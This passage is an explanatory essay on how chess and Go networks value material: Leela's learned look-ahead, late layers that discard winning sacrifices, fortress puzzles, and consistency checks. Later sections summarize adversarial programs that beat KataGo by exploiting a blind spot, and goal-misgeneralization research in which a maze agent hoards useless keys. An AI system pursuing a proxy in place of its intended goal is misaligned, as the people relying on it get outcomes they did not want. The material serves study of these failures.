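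Putting a piece back has side effects that would count towards *I*. For example, a knight on its original square may defend something or block a rook. Averaging over several harmless squares would reduce the problem, as would repeating the test on many attacking positions and comparing them with quiet positions of similar material. The values should come from the value head without search, unlike Spinnato's measurements of single pieces, which included Stockfish's search.

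The same test could show what changed between Kramnik's checkpoints. If the 128,000-step copy gives the attacks a lower value in the third row and the same *I*, it has learned to judge attacks more accurately. If *I* itself is smaller, it no longer reduces the penalty for the missing piece as much when there is an attack.

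## Why does Leela sometimes find a sacrifice and then not play it?

In some chess puzzles, the middle layers of Leela's network rank the winning move first, but the output ranks a safer move first. More than half of these puzzles involve a sacrifice. The last layers seem to favour safer moves, but the value head usually rates the position after the winning move higher than the position after the safer one. Overvaluing the sacrificed piece is therefore probably not the main reason for the mistake. These mistakes occur when the network chooses a move without search, and the full program usually finds the right move by searching.

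### Looking ahead without search

A sacrifice makes sense only because of the moves that follow it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Leela's network represents those later moves when it chooses the first one. The network studied was a transformer with 15 layers (0 to 14) that represents each of the 64 squares separately.

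In one puzzle, White's knight moves to g6 with check, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves. The network receives only the starting position. If it looks ahead, its activations on the h4 square should affect how likely it is to play the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version of it did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Before the filtering, the share was 47%.

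Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each position, choosing changes that affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. Much as Du did with ladders in Go, they copied activations from the altered board into the calculation for the original, one square and one layer at a time. Copying the layer 10 activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares that play no special part in the puzzle averaged 0.55.

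Attention head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight for those two landing squares to zero lowered the right move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. Other heads follow the lines along which knights, bishops or rooks move. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked the information that the heads for the relevant piece carried from the third move's landing square. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles.

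They also trained a probe to predict where the third move lands, given the first move's landing square *t*<sub>1</sub>:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1}\right)$$

Here **h**<sub>*y*</sub> holds the activations on square *y*, and *U* and *V* are the probe's learned matrices. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

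Jenner and colleagues' main results concern the policy head, but they found the same pattern for the value head. They tested only hard puzzles that the network solves, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also don't describe exactly how it looks ahead.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since a probe predicts its landing square poorly, though better than on a random network. Cruz also grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head 12 of layer 12 matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when the opponent accepts a sacrifice. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer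 matters more in other positions.

In another test, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly split between two first moves. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so the network's choice seems to depend on more than one continuation. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Reading a move off each layer

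Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a paper they last revised in November 2026, looked at puzzles that the same network gets wrong. Their method comes from research on language models, where it is known as the logit lens. It estimates which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer:

1. Run the network as usual up to layer *k*.
2. Set everything that the later layers would add to zero, but keep the way they rescale the activations.
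3. Apply the network's own policy head to the result.

This method involves no training, because a decoder trained to imitate the final output would have hidden the disagreements between layers that the method is meant to reveal.

In a tournament between these layer-by-layer policies, layer 10 had an Elo rating of 1082, layer 12 had 1356, layer 13 had 1670 and the full network had 2268. The last layer therefore makes the network much stronger overall, even though it sometimes discards the right move.

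A puzzle is "forgotten" if the right move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the output. With so many layers, one could rank the right move first by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore built a stricter set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, in which a weaker network gave the first move a probability below 5% and the full network gave each of the player's later moves more than 50%. This means the full network could finish the combination once the first move had been played. In 44% of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first at layer 13, so the final layer displaced it. In the others, it lost first place earlier.

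Sandmann and colleagues found a sacrifice in the solutions of 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones. Forgetting is linked to sacrifices, but reluctance to give up material can't be the whole explanation, because 43% of forgotten puzzles have no sacrifice in their solutions.

The network still looks ahead in these puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In one puzzle, the right move is a queen capture that forces checkmate. Its probability was 88.3% at layer 12 but 5.8% in the output, where a queen retreat led with 37.0%. When the researchers zeroed the single attention weight that links the third move to the first, the queen capture's probability fell to 1.0%. The look-ahead was still supporting the capture, but other influences outweighed it.

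### A rook sacrifice that falls from 88% to 12%

In another forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on g4 with the rook, giving check. White takes the rook, and Black wins more material in return. These are the probabilities of that move and of the two moves that overtake it:

| Policy read from | Rook takes on g4 | Rook to f1, check | Rook to h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 11.5% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Layer 4 | 71.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
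| Layer 10 | 88.0% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Layer 12 | 86.9% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Layer 13 | 61.0% | 16.9% | 5.0% |
| Output | 12.1% | 40.4% | 23.0% |

The sacrifice ranks first from layer 4 to layer 13 and then drops to third. Its log-odds fall by about 4 between layer 10 and the output. Both moves that overtake it keep the rook, and Stockfish rates them as nearly even, at −0.05 and −0.15 from Black's side, compared with +6.10 for the sacrifice.

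The value head gives a very different ranking. These are its predictions for Black after each move:

| Position after | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 | 97.9% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Rook to f1, check | 0.8% | 25.6% | 73.6% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.9% | 35.8% | 63.3% |

So the policy head gives its highest probability to a move that the value head rates as a probable loss, and only 12.1% to one it rates as an almost certain win. In the first of these positions, White has not yet taken the rook, so the value head's evaluation has to account for the loss of the rook and for what Black gets in return.

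Late layers can also favor a sacrifice. In one puzzle that the network solves, Black can capture material at once with a rook or give up a bishop to win more. The rook capture leads with 86.8% at layer 3 but ends at 0.2%. The bishop sacrifice rises from 0.3% to 92.9%, mostly after layer 11.

### Steering against caution

To find out what the late layers prefer, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's favoured moves change Stockfish 8's terms. For a concept *c*, such as king safety, and a layer *ℓ*, the expected change is

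$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

where *s* is the current position, *s<sub>m</sub>* is the position after move *m*, and π<sub>*ℓ*</sub>(*m*) is the probability that layer *ℓ* gives the move. If a layer splits its probability equally between a move that raises king safety by 20 points and one that lowers it by 10, the expected change is +5.

On average, across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, Leela's early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11 onwards, the network gives more weight to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

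A correlation between caution and forgetting would not show that one causes the other, so they changed the activations directly. For each concept, they found the direction in which changing a layer's activations most increases the output's preference for that concept. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations on every square:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, n\, \mathbf{v}$$

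Here **v** is the direction, scaled to length 1, *n* is the average size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α steers the network away from the concept.

The best result came from steering at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers chose the steering strength on a random half of 10,000 puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than steering in random directions produced. Steering against the safety of the network's own king also helped, but only in the last layers. At the strength that worked best on all the puzzles, the steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

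Steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in this sample and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Judging by these percentages, only about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles. Because steering also helped when the last layers had no correct answer to override, it seems to favour aggressive moves in general as well as undo the override. That suits puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice or an attack, but it could weaken play in quieter positions.

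In a separate test on the stricter set of forgotten puzzles, steering with the same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,595 puzzles left after removing the 53 that also appeared in the first sample.

Steering with these concepts might work only because they stand in for types of move. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead, so any push towards captures and checks would solve more of them. Sandmann and colleagues tested this with 31 of Stockfish's terms. Terms that better distinguish these types of move do tend to steer the network better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts (the opponent's threats, the network's own threats and the exposure of the enemy king) worked clearly better than this relationship predicts.

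Steering with Stockfish's threat and king safety terms had larger and more consistent effects than steering with its other terms, including material. However, the threat term includes undefended pieces, so a network that plays to reduce the opponent's threats may partly be protecting its material.

Forgotten puzzles also appeared in several other Leela networks of different sizes and generations, but the steering experiments covered only one network. The experiments also don't show which parts of the last layers produce the caution.

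### Where the value head agrees and disagrees

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the policy head's preferred move. The rook sacrifice is a typical case. The bias against sacrifices is mostly confined to the policy head.

The two heads don't disagree about the same position, however. Before the move, the value head also misses the win. These are its average predictions for the player to move:

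| Puzzles | Win, before the move | Draw, before | Loss, before | Win, after the right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low rating with the Bellman equation, according to which a position is worth the average of the positions that a player's moves lead to:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s_m)$$

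In forgotten puzzles, the policy head gives the right move an average probability of 16.9%, and the value head gives an average chance of winning of about 76% after it. If each move's chance of winning is weighted by its policy probability, the right move contributes 12.8 percentage points. The other moves contribute about 10 more, for a total of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head predicts directly. On average, then, the value head rates a forgotten position as if the player will probably miss the winning move.

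This match doesn't make the low rating correct. The value head learns from self-play games in which the program searches before every move, and the search finds nearly all of these solutions. A value head that predicted such games perfectly would rate the puzzle position almost as highly as the position after the right move. The two heads share the body of the network, so they probably fail on the same positions.

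The value head also has an easier task after the right move, because the win is one move closer and the opponent often has only one sensible reply. This partly explains its higher rating. Still, if it always gave too much weight to missing pieces, it should also underrate many sacrifices after the first move, yet it seldom rates them below the safer alternative.

### What search recovers

The training objective doesn't seem to favor the safer moves. Leela's policy head learns to match the visit counts of a self-play search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings used to train the network. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. By the training loss, the policy at layer 13 was closer to these visit counts than the output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3%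 of solved ones.

The positions where Leela finds a sacrifice but doesn't play it probably never occurred in training. If they had, training would have pushed the network towards the sacrifice. Most likely, the network learned to be cautious because caution works in most of the positions it trained on, and it stays cautious in puzzles where caution fails.

They also ran the full engine with its normal settings. One version used the policy from the output and the other used the policy read from layer 13, with the same value head in both. These are the shares of forgotten puzzles in which the engine played the right first move:

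| Positions searched | Policy from the output | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

In a forgotten puzzle, the policy head's first choice is wrong by definition, so the engine plays the wrong move if it searches only one position. With more search, it visits the sacrifice more often because the value head rates the resulting position highly. A low initial probability delays this, so the policy's caution usually slows the search rather than losing the game. On puzzles that the network already solves, the output's policy is the better guide when the engine searches very little.

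The training search missed the right move in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of those 49, the value head rates the position after the right move as losing, so the search gives it few visits. Choosing moves less cautiously would not be enough to fix these misses, because the evaluation is wrong.

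## When does a network keep valuing what has become worthless?

Extra material is worthless when its owner can't use it. Chess has many such positions, and puzzle composers have built some in which one side is 29 points ahead and still can't win. AlphaZero and Stockfish often misjudge them.

A network may overvalue useless pieces because its value head gives every extra piece some value wherever it stands. Each useless piece should then push the evaluation further towards its owner. Alternatively, the network may be unreliable on boards unlike those it trained on. It should then also make errors on strange boards with level material, and those errors needn't favour the side with more pieces. Most of the evidence fits the second explanation better, though a network may still rely on material when the board is unfamiliar. KataGo showed a related weakness in Go when it rated large encircling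 groups as safe even though its opponent could capture them.

### Three draws

In a wrong-coloured-bishop ending, the bishop can't control the square where its own pawn would promote. Suppose White has a king on f5, a bishop on d3 and a pawn on h5, and Black has only a king on h8. The pawn has to promote on h8, a dark square, but the bishop moves only on light squares. Black's king can move between h8 and the squares beside it, and White can at best stalemate it, so the game is a draw even though White is four points ahead. With a dark-squared bishop, White would win.

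A fortress is a set-up that the side with more material can't break into. One of the 53 puzzles on which Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero in *Diversifying AI* is an example. White has a king on b5, a bishop on f7 and pawns on e4, f5 and g6. Black has a king on f8 and pawns on e5, f6 and g7. Black's pawns all stand on dark squares, where the light-squared bishop can't attack them, and White's pawns block them from moving. Black draws by moving the king back and forth between f8 and e7. In another version of the puzzle, White has nine light-squared bishops, a lead of 27 points, and the position is still a draw.

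The mathematician Roger Penrose proposed the best-known puzzle of this kind. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a7, b6, c5, b4 and a3. Black is 29 points ahead, but Black's own pieces and pawns surround the queen and rooks, and White's pawn on c6 keeps the black king from escaping to b7. Black can move only the bishops, which are all on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Capturing either rook with a pawn would free Black's pieces and lose.

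### What AlphaZero and Stockfish make of them

The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks on fortresses in 2021, adding pieces to some positions and removing them from others. According to Zahavy and colleagues' summary of the results, even the best network failed to solve all the positions with a million simulations per move. The search often barely explored the right move, and in other cases it chose the right move but misjudged the position. Steingrimsson suggested that a varied group of players might solve more fortresses.

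Zahavy and colleagues tried this with ten versions of AlphaZero that share one network. An extra input identifies the player. Nine of the players earn an additional reward for games in which their pieces stand on different squares from the other players' pieces, and the tenth learns from game results alone. Together, the ten play as many training games as a single AlphaZero would.

A program solved a puzzle in the Penrose set if its evaluation after searching was within 0.25 of the true result, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. These are the shares of the 53 puzzles that each program solved. The other programs had 20 minutes per position, and the AlphaZero players had 100 million simulations:

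| Program | Solved |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 (hand-written evaluation) | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 (neural network) | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 (Stockfish with added fortress detection) | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 45.3% |
| The group's player that learned from results alone | 50.3% |
| The group, with one player chosen from the search statistics | 49.7% |
| The group, if any player's correct answer counts | 54.7% |

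The true result is a draw in 46 of the 53 puzzles, so a program that rated everything as a draw would have solved 87%. You can only reach the group's best score by knowing in advance which player is right. When the program had to choose a player itself, it did no better than the player that learned from results alone. Some of the players solved two famous Penrose positions that AlphaZero missed. But the researchers trained only one group and one AlphaZero at this scale, so part of the difference may be chance.

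Stockfish 8 did worst, as expected, since its evaluation mostly adds up piece values. But Stockfish 15 also has a better search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its network.

### Adding useless pieces one at a time

The puzzle set includes variants of the Penrose position, with comments on how a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, evaluated them. All of these are draws:

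| Black's pieces | Black's lead in points | Stockfish's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop | 23 | Draw |
| The same, with three extra pawns | 26 | Draw |
| The same, with four extra pawns | 27 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, two bishops | 26 | Wrong |
| Three rooks, one bishop | 19 | Draw |
| Three rooks, two bishops | 22 | Black is winning |

Whether Stockfish misjudges a position depends more on the number of bishops than on the total material lead. A second free bishop gives Black many more possible moves, while extra pawns soon run out of them. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that Stockfish misjudges positions once the lead passes some threshold, but it was right about a lead of 26 points and wrong about one of 22.

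In a different locked position, adding a black rook made the draw easier for Stockfish to recognise. The rook took the last free squares from Black's pieces, which probably brought stalemates within reach of the search. A fixed value for rooks would have made the evaluation less accurate.

In one pair of variants, Stockfish does seem to give bishops a fixed value. It correctly evaluated a position as a draw when Black had two rooks and three bishops against White's three bishops. When White had six more bishops, all useless and on light squares, it evaluated White as winning. White's material lead was only six points, far smaller than the leads Stockfish discounted in the table.

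These verdicts come from the full program, so they reflect its search as well as its evaluation. They are also brief comments on selected positions, without scores.

### Training on the puzzles

Zahavy and colleagues also let AlphaZero start half of its training games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. The share of Penrose puzzles it solved rose from 3.64% to 96.23%. (Elsewhere the paper reports 40.9% for a comparable AlphaZero without explaining the difference, which might be due to a stricter tolerance.) AlphaZero's design can therefore represent that these pieces are useless, but ordinary games provided little incentive to learn this.

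What AlphaZero learned from the puzzles didn't carry over to unfamiliar kinds of locked position. When the researchers divided the set at random, training on 36 puzzles and testing on the other 17, AlphaZero solved 15 of the 17, most of which had close variants in the training set. When they held out the Penrose position and all its variants instead, it solved only 2 of 17. AlphaZero seems to have learned particular blocked structures. If training had simply lowered the value it gave to extra pieces on crowded boards, it should have done well on both tests.

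### Leela and Stockfish since 2024

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a Leela-style network, CF-240M, that recognises some fortresses without search. In one position it finds the only drawing move, king to g7, and evaluates the result as a draw. In another, it pushes a pawn to b4, trapping a white rook on b3, but only if a white pawn on b2 blocks the rook's retreat. The paper presents these as examples, so they don't show how often the network succeeds.

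The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) analyses a tournament game from April 2025 in which Leela built a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish, playing White, had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and an attack on the king. It evaluated its position as almost certainly winning. On move 47, Leela gave up its queen to close the position, leaving Stockfish's queen and rooks no way in. Stockfish tried giving up a rook on move 83, but the players agreed a draw on move 132. We can't tell from one game whether Leela's value head rated the fortress as drawn or its search found the draw.

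People also keep valuing material that has become worthless. In a 1970 game, Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight in a losing position. Arshak Petrosian took it at once, and Hazai closed the position and drew. According to The Spectator, Petrosian could have won by delaying the capture.

According to the notes for Stockfish 18, changes to the search significantly improved its evaluation of fortresses, but the notes give no test results. One of these changes extends "correction history", which adjusts the network's evaluations using what the search later finds. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* describes the original version, in which the program records how far the search result differed from the evaluation for each arrangement of pawns, then adjusts later evaluations with the same pawns. This suits fortresses because their pawns rarely move. But the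 original adjustment was at most 32 internal units, far less than the material lead of 962 that used to send a position to Stockfish's small network. That network, removed in Stockfish 19, may also have made fortresses harder to recognise, because a fortress that it evaluated as a win never reached the large network.

Either player can end a fortress by claiming a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A contributor to the forum thread *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* explains that Stockfish reduces its score as this limit approaches, but only to about half. The score used to fall to zero, until automatic tuning of the program's parameters changed this. The tuning presumably favoured a weaker reduction because it works better in ordinary games, where a side that makes quiet moves for a while is often still making progress.

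### Boards that should score alike

A network can also be wrong about unusual positions that have nothing to do with extra material. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared Leela's evaluations of pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, so this comparison can reveal errors even when the correct value is unknown.

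For example, a board without pawns or castling rights has the same value after a rotation or reflection. The researchers generated 200,000 such boards at random and gave both sides identical sets of pieces, so material was always level. For the other checks, they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela searched 400 positions before each evaluation, on its scale from −1 to +1:

| Evaluations compared | Differ by more than 0.1 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
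|---|---|---|
| A pawnless board and its rotations and reflections | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| A position and the same position with colours swapped | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Leela made the most errors on the boards least like its training games, even though neither side had extra material. The comparison is uneven, because each pawnless board had seven altered versions and the table counts the largest difference. Swapping colours is also an easy test for a network that sees every board from the point of view of the side to move. Still, these failures can't come from a weight on the material balance, because that balance is always zero on these boards.

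Fluri and colleagues then looked for worse failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the boards with the largest errors. With 1,600 positions searched per evaluation, it found differences above 0.75 up to nine times as often as random sampling did. Random tests therefore understate how badly an unusual position can mislead Leela.

Stockfish also failed these checks, both with its neural network and with its hand-written formula. With 81,000 positions searched, the formula's evaluations of rotated and reflected boards differed by more than 0.5 in 6.9% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the neural network.

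### Rare endings with a known answer

Endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with few pieces, allow a more direct test of the effect of rarity. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with these tables for endings with three or four pieces. A queen usually wins against a rook, and only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions they tested were draws. Leela's policy head chose a losing move in 2.0% of those draws, but gave up the win in only 0.15% of the winning positions.

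Within this ending, the policy head also made more errors at distances from checkmate with fewer positions. Haque and colleagues found the same pattern in the other four-piece endings. They counted positions in the tables, not in Leela's training games, so the link to rarity in training is indirect. These are also errors in choosing moves, so they don't show whether the value head overrates the queen.

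### When search corrects the error

Search removed nearly all the mistakes in these endings. With 1,600 simulations, Leela chose a losing move in about 0.001% of the drawn queen-against-rook positions. Search needs more simulations to correct a mistake when the value head is wrong about the positions that follow. In one pawn ending, the policy head preferred the winning move, but the value head's errors led the search to choose a drawing move until it had run about 2,700 simulations.

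The consistency checks also show search helping, with diminishing returns. These are the shares of master positions in which Leela's evaluation changed after its own recommended move:

| Positions searched | Change above 0.1 | Change above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

Fortresses are harder to correct this way. A sacrifice pays off within a few moves, so the search soon reaches positions that the value head judges correctly. In a fortress, the position after 20 moves looks much like the one before. Suppose the true result is a draw, with a value of 0, and the value head's output for the *i*-th position in the search is

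$$v(s_i) = b + \varepsilon_i$$

where *b* is an error common to every position in the fortress and ε<sub>*i*</sub> is an error particular to that position. The search averages *N* of these outputs:

$$Q = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i$$

If the individual errors are independent and typically 0.3, averaging 10,000 of them leaves an error of about 0.003. The common error *b* does not shrink as *N* grows, so if *b* is 0.8, the search still returns about 0.8.

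Search can correct the network's overestimate through the repetition rule, because a line that repeats a position three times ends in a draw and contributes exactly 0. If 10% of the search's lines end this way, *Q* falls to about 0.72. More free pieces mean more ways to avoid repetition, which may be why Stockfish misjudged a position with a second bishop but not one with a more valuable, immobile queen. Stockfish 15 solved 42.3% of the Penrose set with two minutes per position and 56.6% with twenty.

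### KataGo and encircling groups

In Go, the same problem arises when a network judges whether a group of stones is alive. KataGo misjudged large groups that form a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones, rating them as safe until it was too late to save them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program, trained to beat KataGo, that exploited this error and won even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned to exploit it without a computer's help and beat several top programs.

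KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an opponent retrained against the December 2023 version won 65% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer added positions from those games in February 2024. Another opponent still beat the May 2024 version by building larger, more elongated rings. It won less often than the original attack, so the training had made the weakness harder to exploit but had not removed it. The paper notes that people find these positions easy to handle.

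The network may have learned a way of judging life and death that works on ordinary groups but fails when a group closes into a ring. A fixed value for every liberty would not explain why these attacks depend on the ring, because it would make the network overrate large groups in general, since they usually have many liberties. As with the Penrose puzzles, training on some examples helped with similar ones, but the network still misjudged some new shapes.

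### A fixed value or an unfamiliar board

The two explanations can both be partly right. The value head has to output a number even for a board that resembles nothing in training, and it learned from ordinary positions that the side with more pieces usually wins. Lomasov and colleagues also found that probe accuracy drops on shuffled starting positions, which is consistent with networks representing unfamiliar boards less reliably.

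AlphaZero's evaluations without search don't settle the question. In one of the Penrose puzzles, White is 12 points behind in material, but the position is a draw. According to Zahavy and colleagues, the value head predicted a win for White, and search corrected this to a draw. A fixed value for material would have led it to predict a win for Black. However, AlphaZero's value head scores a position for the side to move, so after White's move its output is an evaluation for Black. If the researchers plotted that output without reversing its sign, the network rated the side with more material as winning.

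A clearer test would add useless bishops to a fortress one at a time and record the value head's output without search. Let *L<sub>k</sub>* be the log-odds of the owner's expected score with *k* extra bishops in the fortress, and *O<sub>k</sub>* the same quantity in an ordinary open position. The ratio

$$R_k = \frac{L_k - L_0}{O_k - O_0}$$

is 0 if the network treats the extra bishops as worthless and 1 if it values them as much as it would on an open board. If one bishop raises the log-odds by 1.5 in the open position and by 0.6 in the fortress, *R*<sub>1</sub> is 0.4.

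Extra bishops also make the position more unfamiliar, so the test needs a control that adds equally useless bishops to both sides. If the evaluation moves just as much in the control, unfamiliarity is enough to explain the error. If it moves steadily towards whichever side gets the extra bishops, the network still values them. The puzzle set already contains several suitable families of positions, but Zahavy and colleagues publish the value head's own predictions for only four positions.

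## Does the network value material for its own sake or only predict with it?

A network may rate an extra knight highly only because knights usually lead to wins, or it may keep favouring the knight even when the knight no longer helps. The two kinds of network choose the same moves as long as material leads to wins. In simple mazes, agents have kept collecting objects they could no longer use, but their training had included no cases where those objects were useless. Training on chess or Go constantly includes positions where extra material doesn't help, so a network's rating of material is more likely to be a prediction. In the closest published test, Soemers and colleagues reversed the winning condition of Hex. They measured win rates, so the test doesn't show how quickly the old evaluation faded.

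### Reward, estimate and goal

The reward in chess is the result of the game, which comes only at the end. The value estimate is the network's prediction of that result from an earlier position. A goal is something the system would pursue even if doing so no longer led to that result. Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) discusses the idea that the mind represents both the expected usefulness of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes.

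If *z* is the result, the value estimate *v*(*s*) approximates the average result from position *s*:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,z \mid s\,]$$

Having a knight can raise *V*(*s*) even though the game gives no reward for knights. *V*(*s*) is also an estimate that can be wrong about a position, unlike the reward, which can't be wrong because it defines winning.

Rewarding material for its own sake because it predicts winning can lead to bad play. Suppose a designer noticed that an extra knight raises the expected result, and so gave players 0.01 points for every move on which they had one. A player could then collect 2 points from the knight by delaying checkmate for 200 moves, twice the value of the win. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix means with ends, and that even a slight mixture can lead to behaviour that is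 very bad by the true goal. AlphaZero's designers avoided this problem by rewarding only the result.

### When an estimate acts like a preference

Suppose the value head adds 0.3 for an extra rook in every position, even when the rook is permanently trapped. White can keep the trapped rook and draw, which is worth 0, or give it up for an expected result of 0.2. The value head rates keeping the rook at 0.3, so the engine chooses the draw. As in a fortress, search can't average this error away, because it is the same in every position with the extra rook. Only lines that reach the end of the game reduce it.

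A program that valued the rook for its own sake would still count the 0.3 when the game was over. These are the scores the two programs would give:

| Share of lines that reach the end | Keep the rook, as a prediction | Keep the rook, for its own sake | Give up the rook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the first two rows both programs keep the rook, so their moves don't show which one values material and which only predicts with it. In the last row, the predicting program gives up the rook. In the middlegame, searches rarely reach the end of the game, so a context-free weight on material works like a preference for material. If a program chooses moves from its policy head alone, no actual result ever corrects it.

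### What training leaves behind

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *two notions of a goal*, distinguishes the success metric that shapes an agent during training from the target states the agent then steers towards. Once training stops, only the steering continues. The essay discusses the AI researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target.

According to Turner, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at spotting rubbish and picking it up, but may never care about the reward itself. Training also favours anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training maze, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. Similarly, a chess program could learn to seek extra material because material so often accompanies winning.

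Turner's main argument is about agents that adjust their policy directly from reward, without search. AlphaZero's search counts a checkmate as a win whatever the network predicts, which weakens the analogy between AlphaZero and those agents. Turner still doesn't expect a program that searches with a learned evaluation to pursue reward itself, and suspects that much depends on how much search contributes to each decision.

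The opposite view is that the network uses material only to predict results, because training minimizes the value head's loss, (*z* − *v*)², where *z* is the game's result and *v* is the network's estimate. If the network overrates positions with a shut-in rook, games from those positions produce errors, and training lowers the estimate. The loss is smallest when *v*(*s*) equals the average result from position *s*, so a fully trained network gives a rook only the value that the results support. If rooks stopped helping to win games, further training would remove that value.

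The two views are compatible where training supplied plenty of evidence, but they differ in positions that training rarely covered, where the loss barely constrains the estimate.

### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues built a maze in which an agent collects keys and earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then reversed the ratio, so that half the keys were useless.

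The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward and gained it nothing. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues conclude that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible and to visit chests now and then. They suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

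Either valuing keys for their own sake or only predicting with them could explain this behavior. In training, every key could open a chest, so giving each key the same value was accurate. The agent had no evidence that a key's value depends on the number of chests left.

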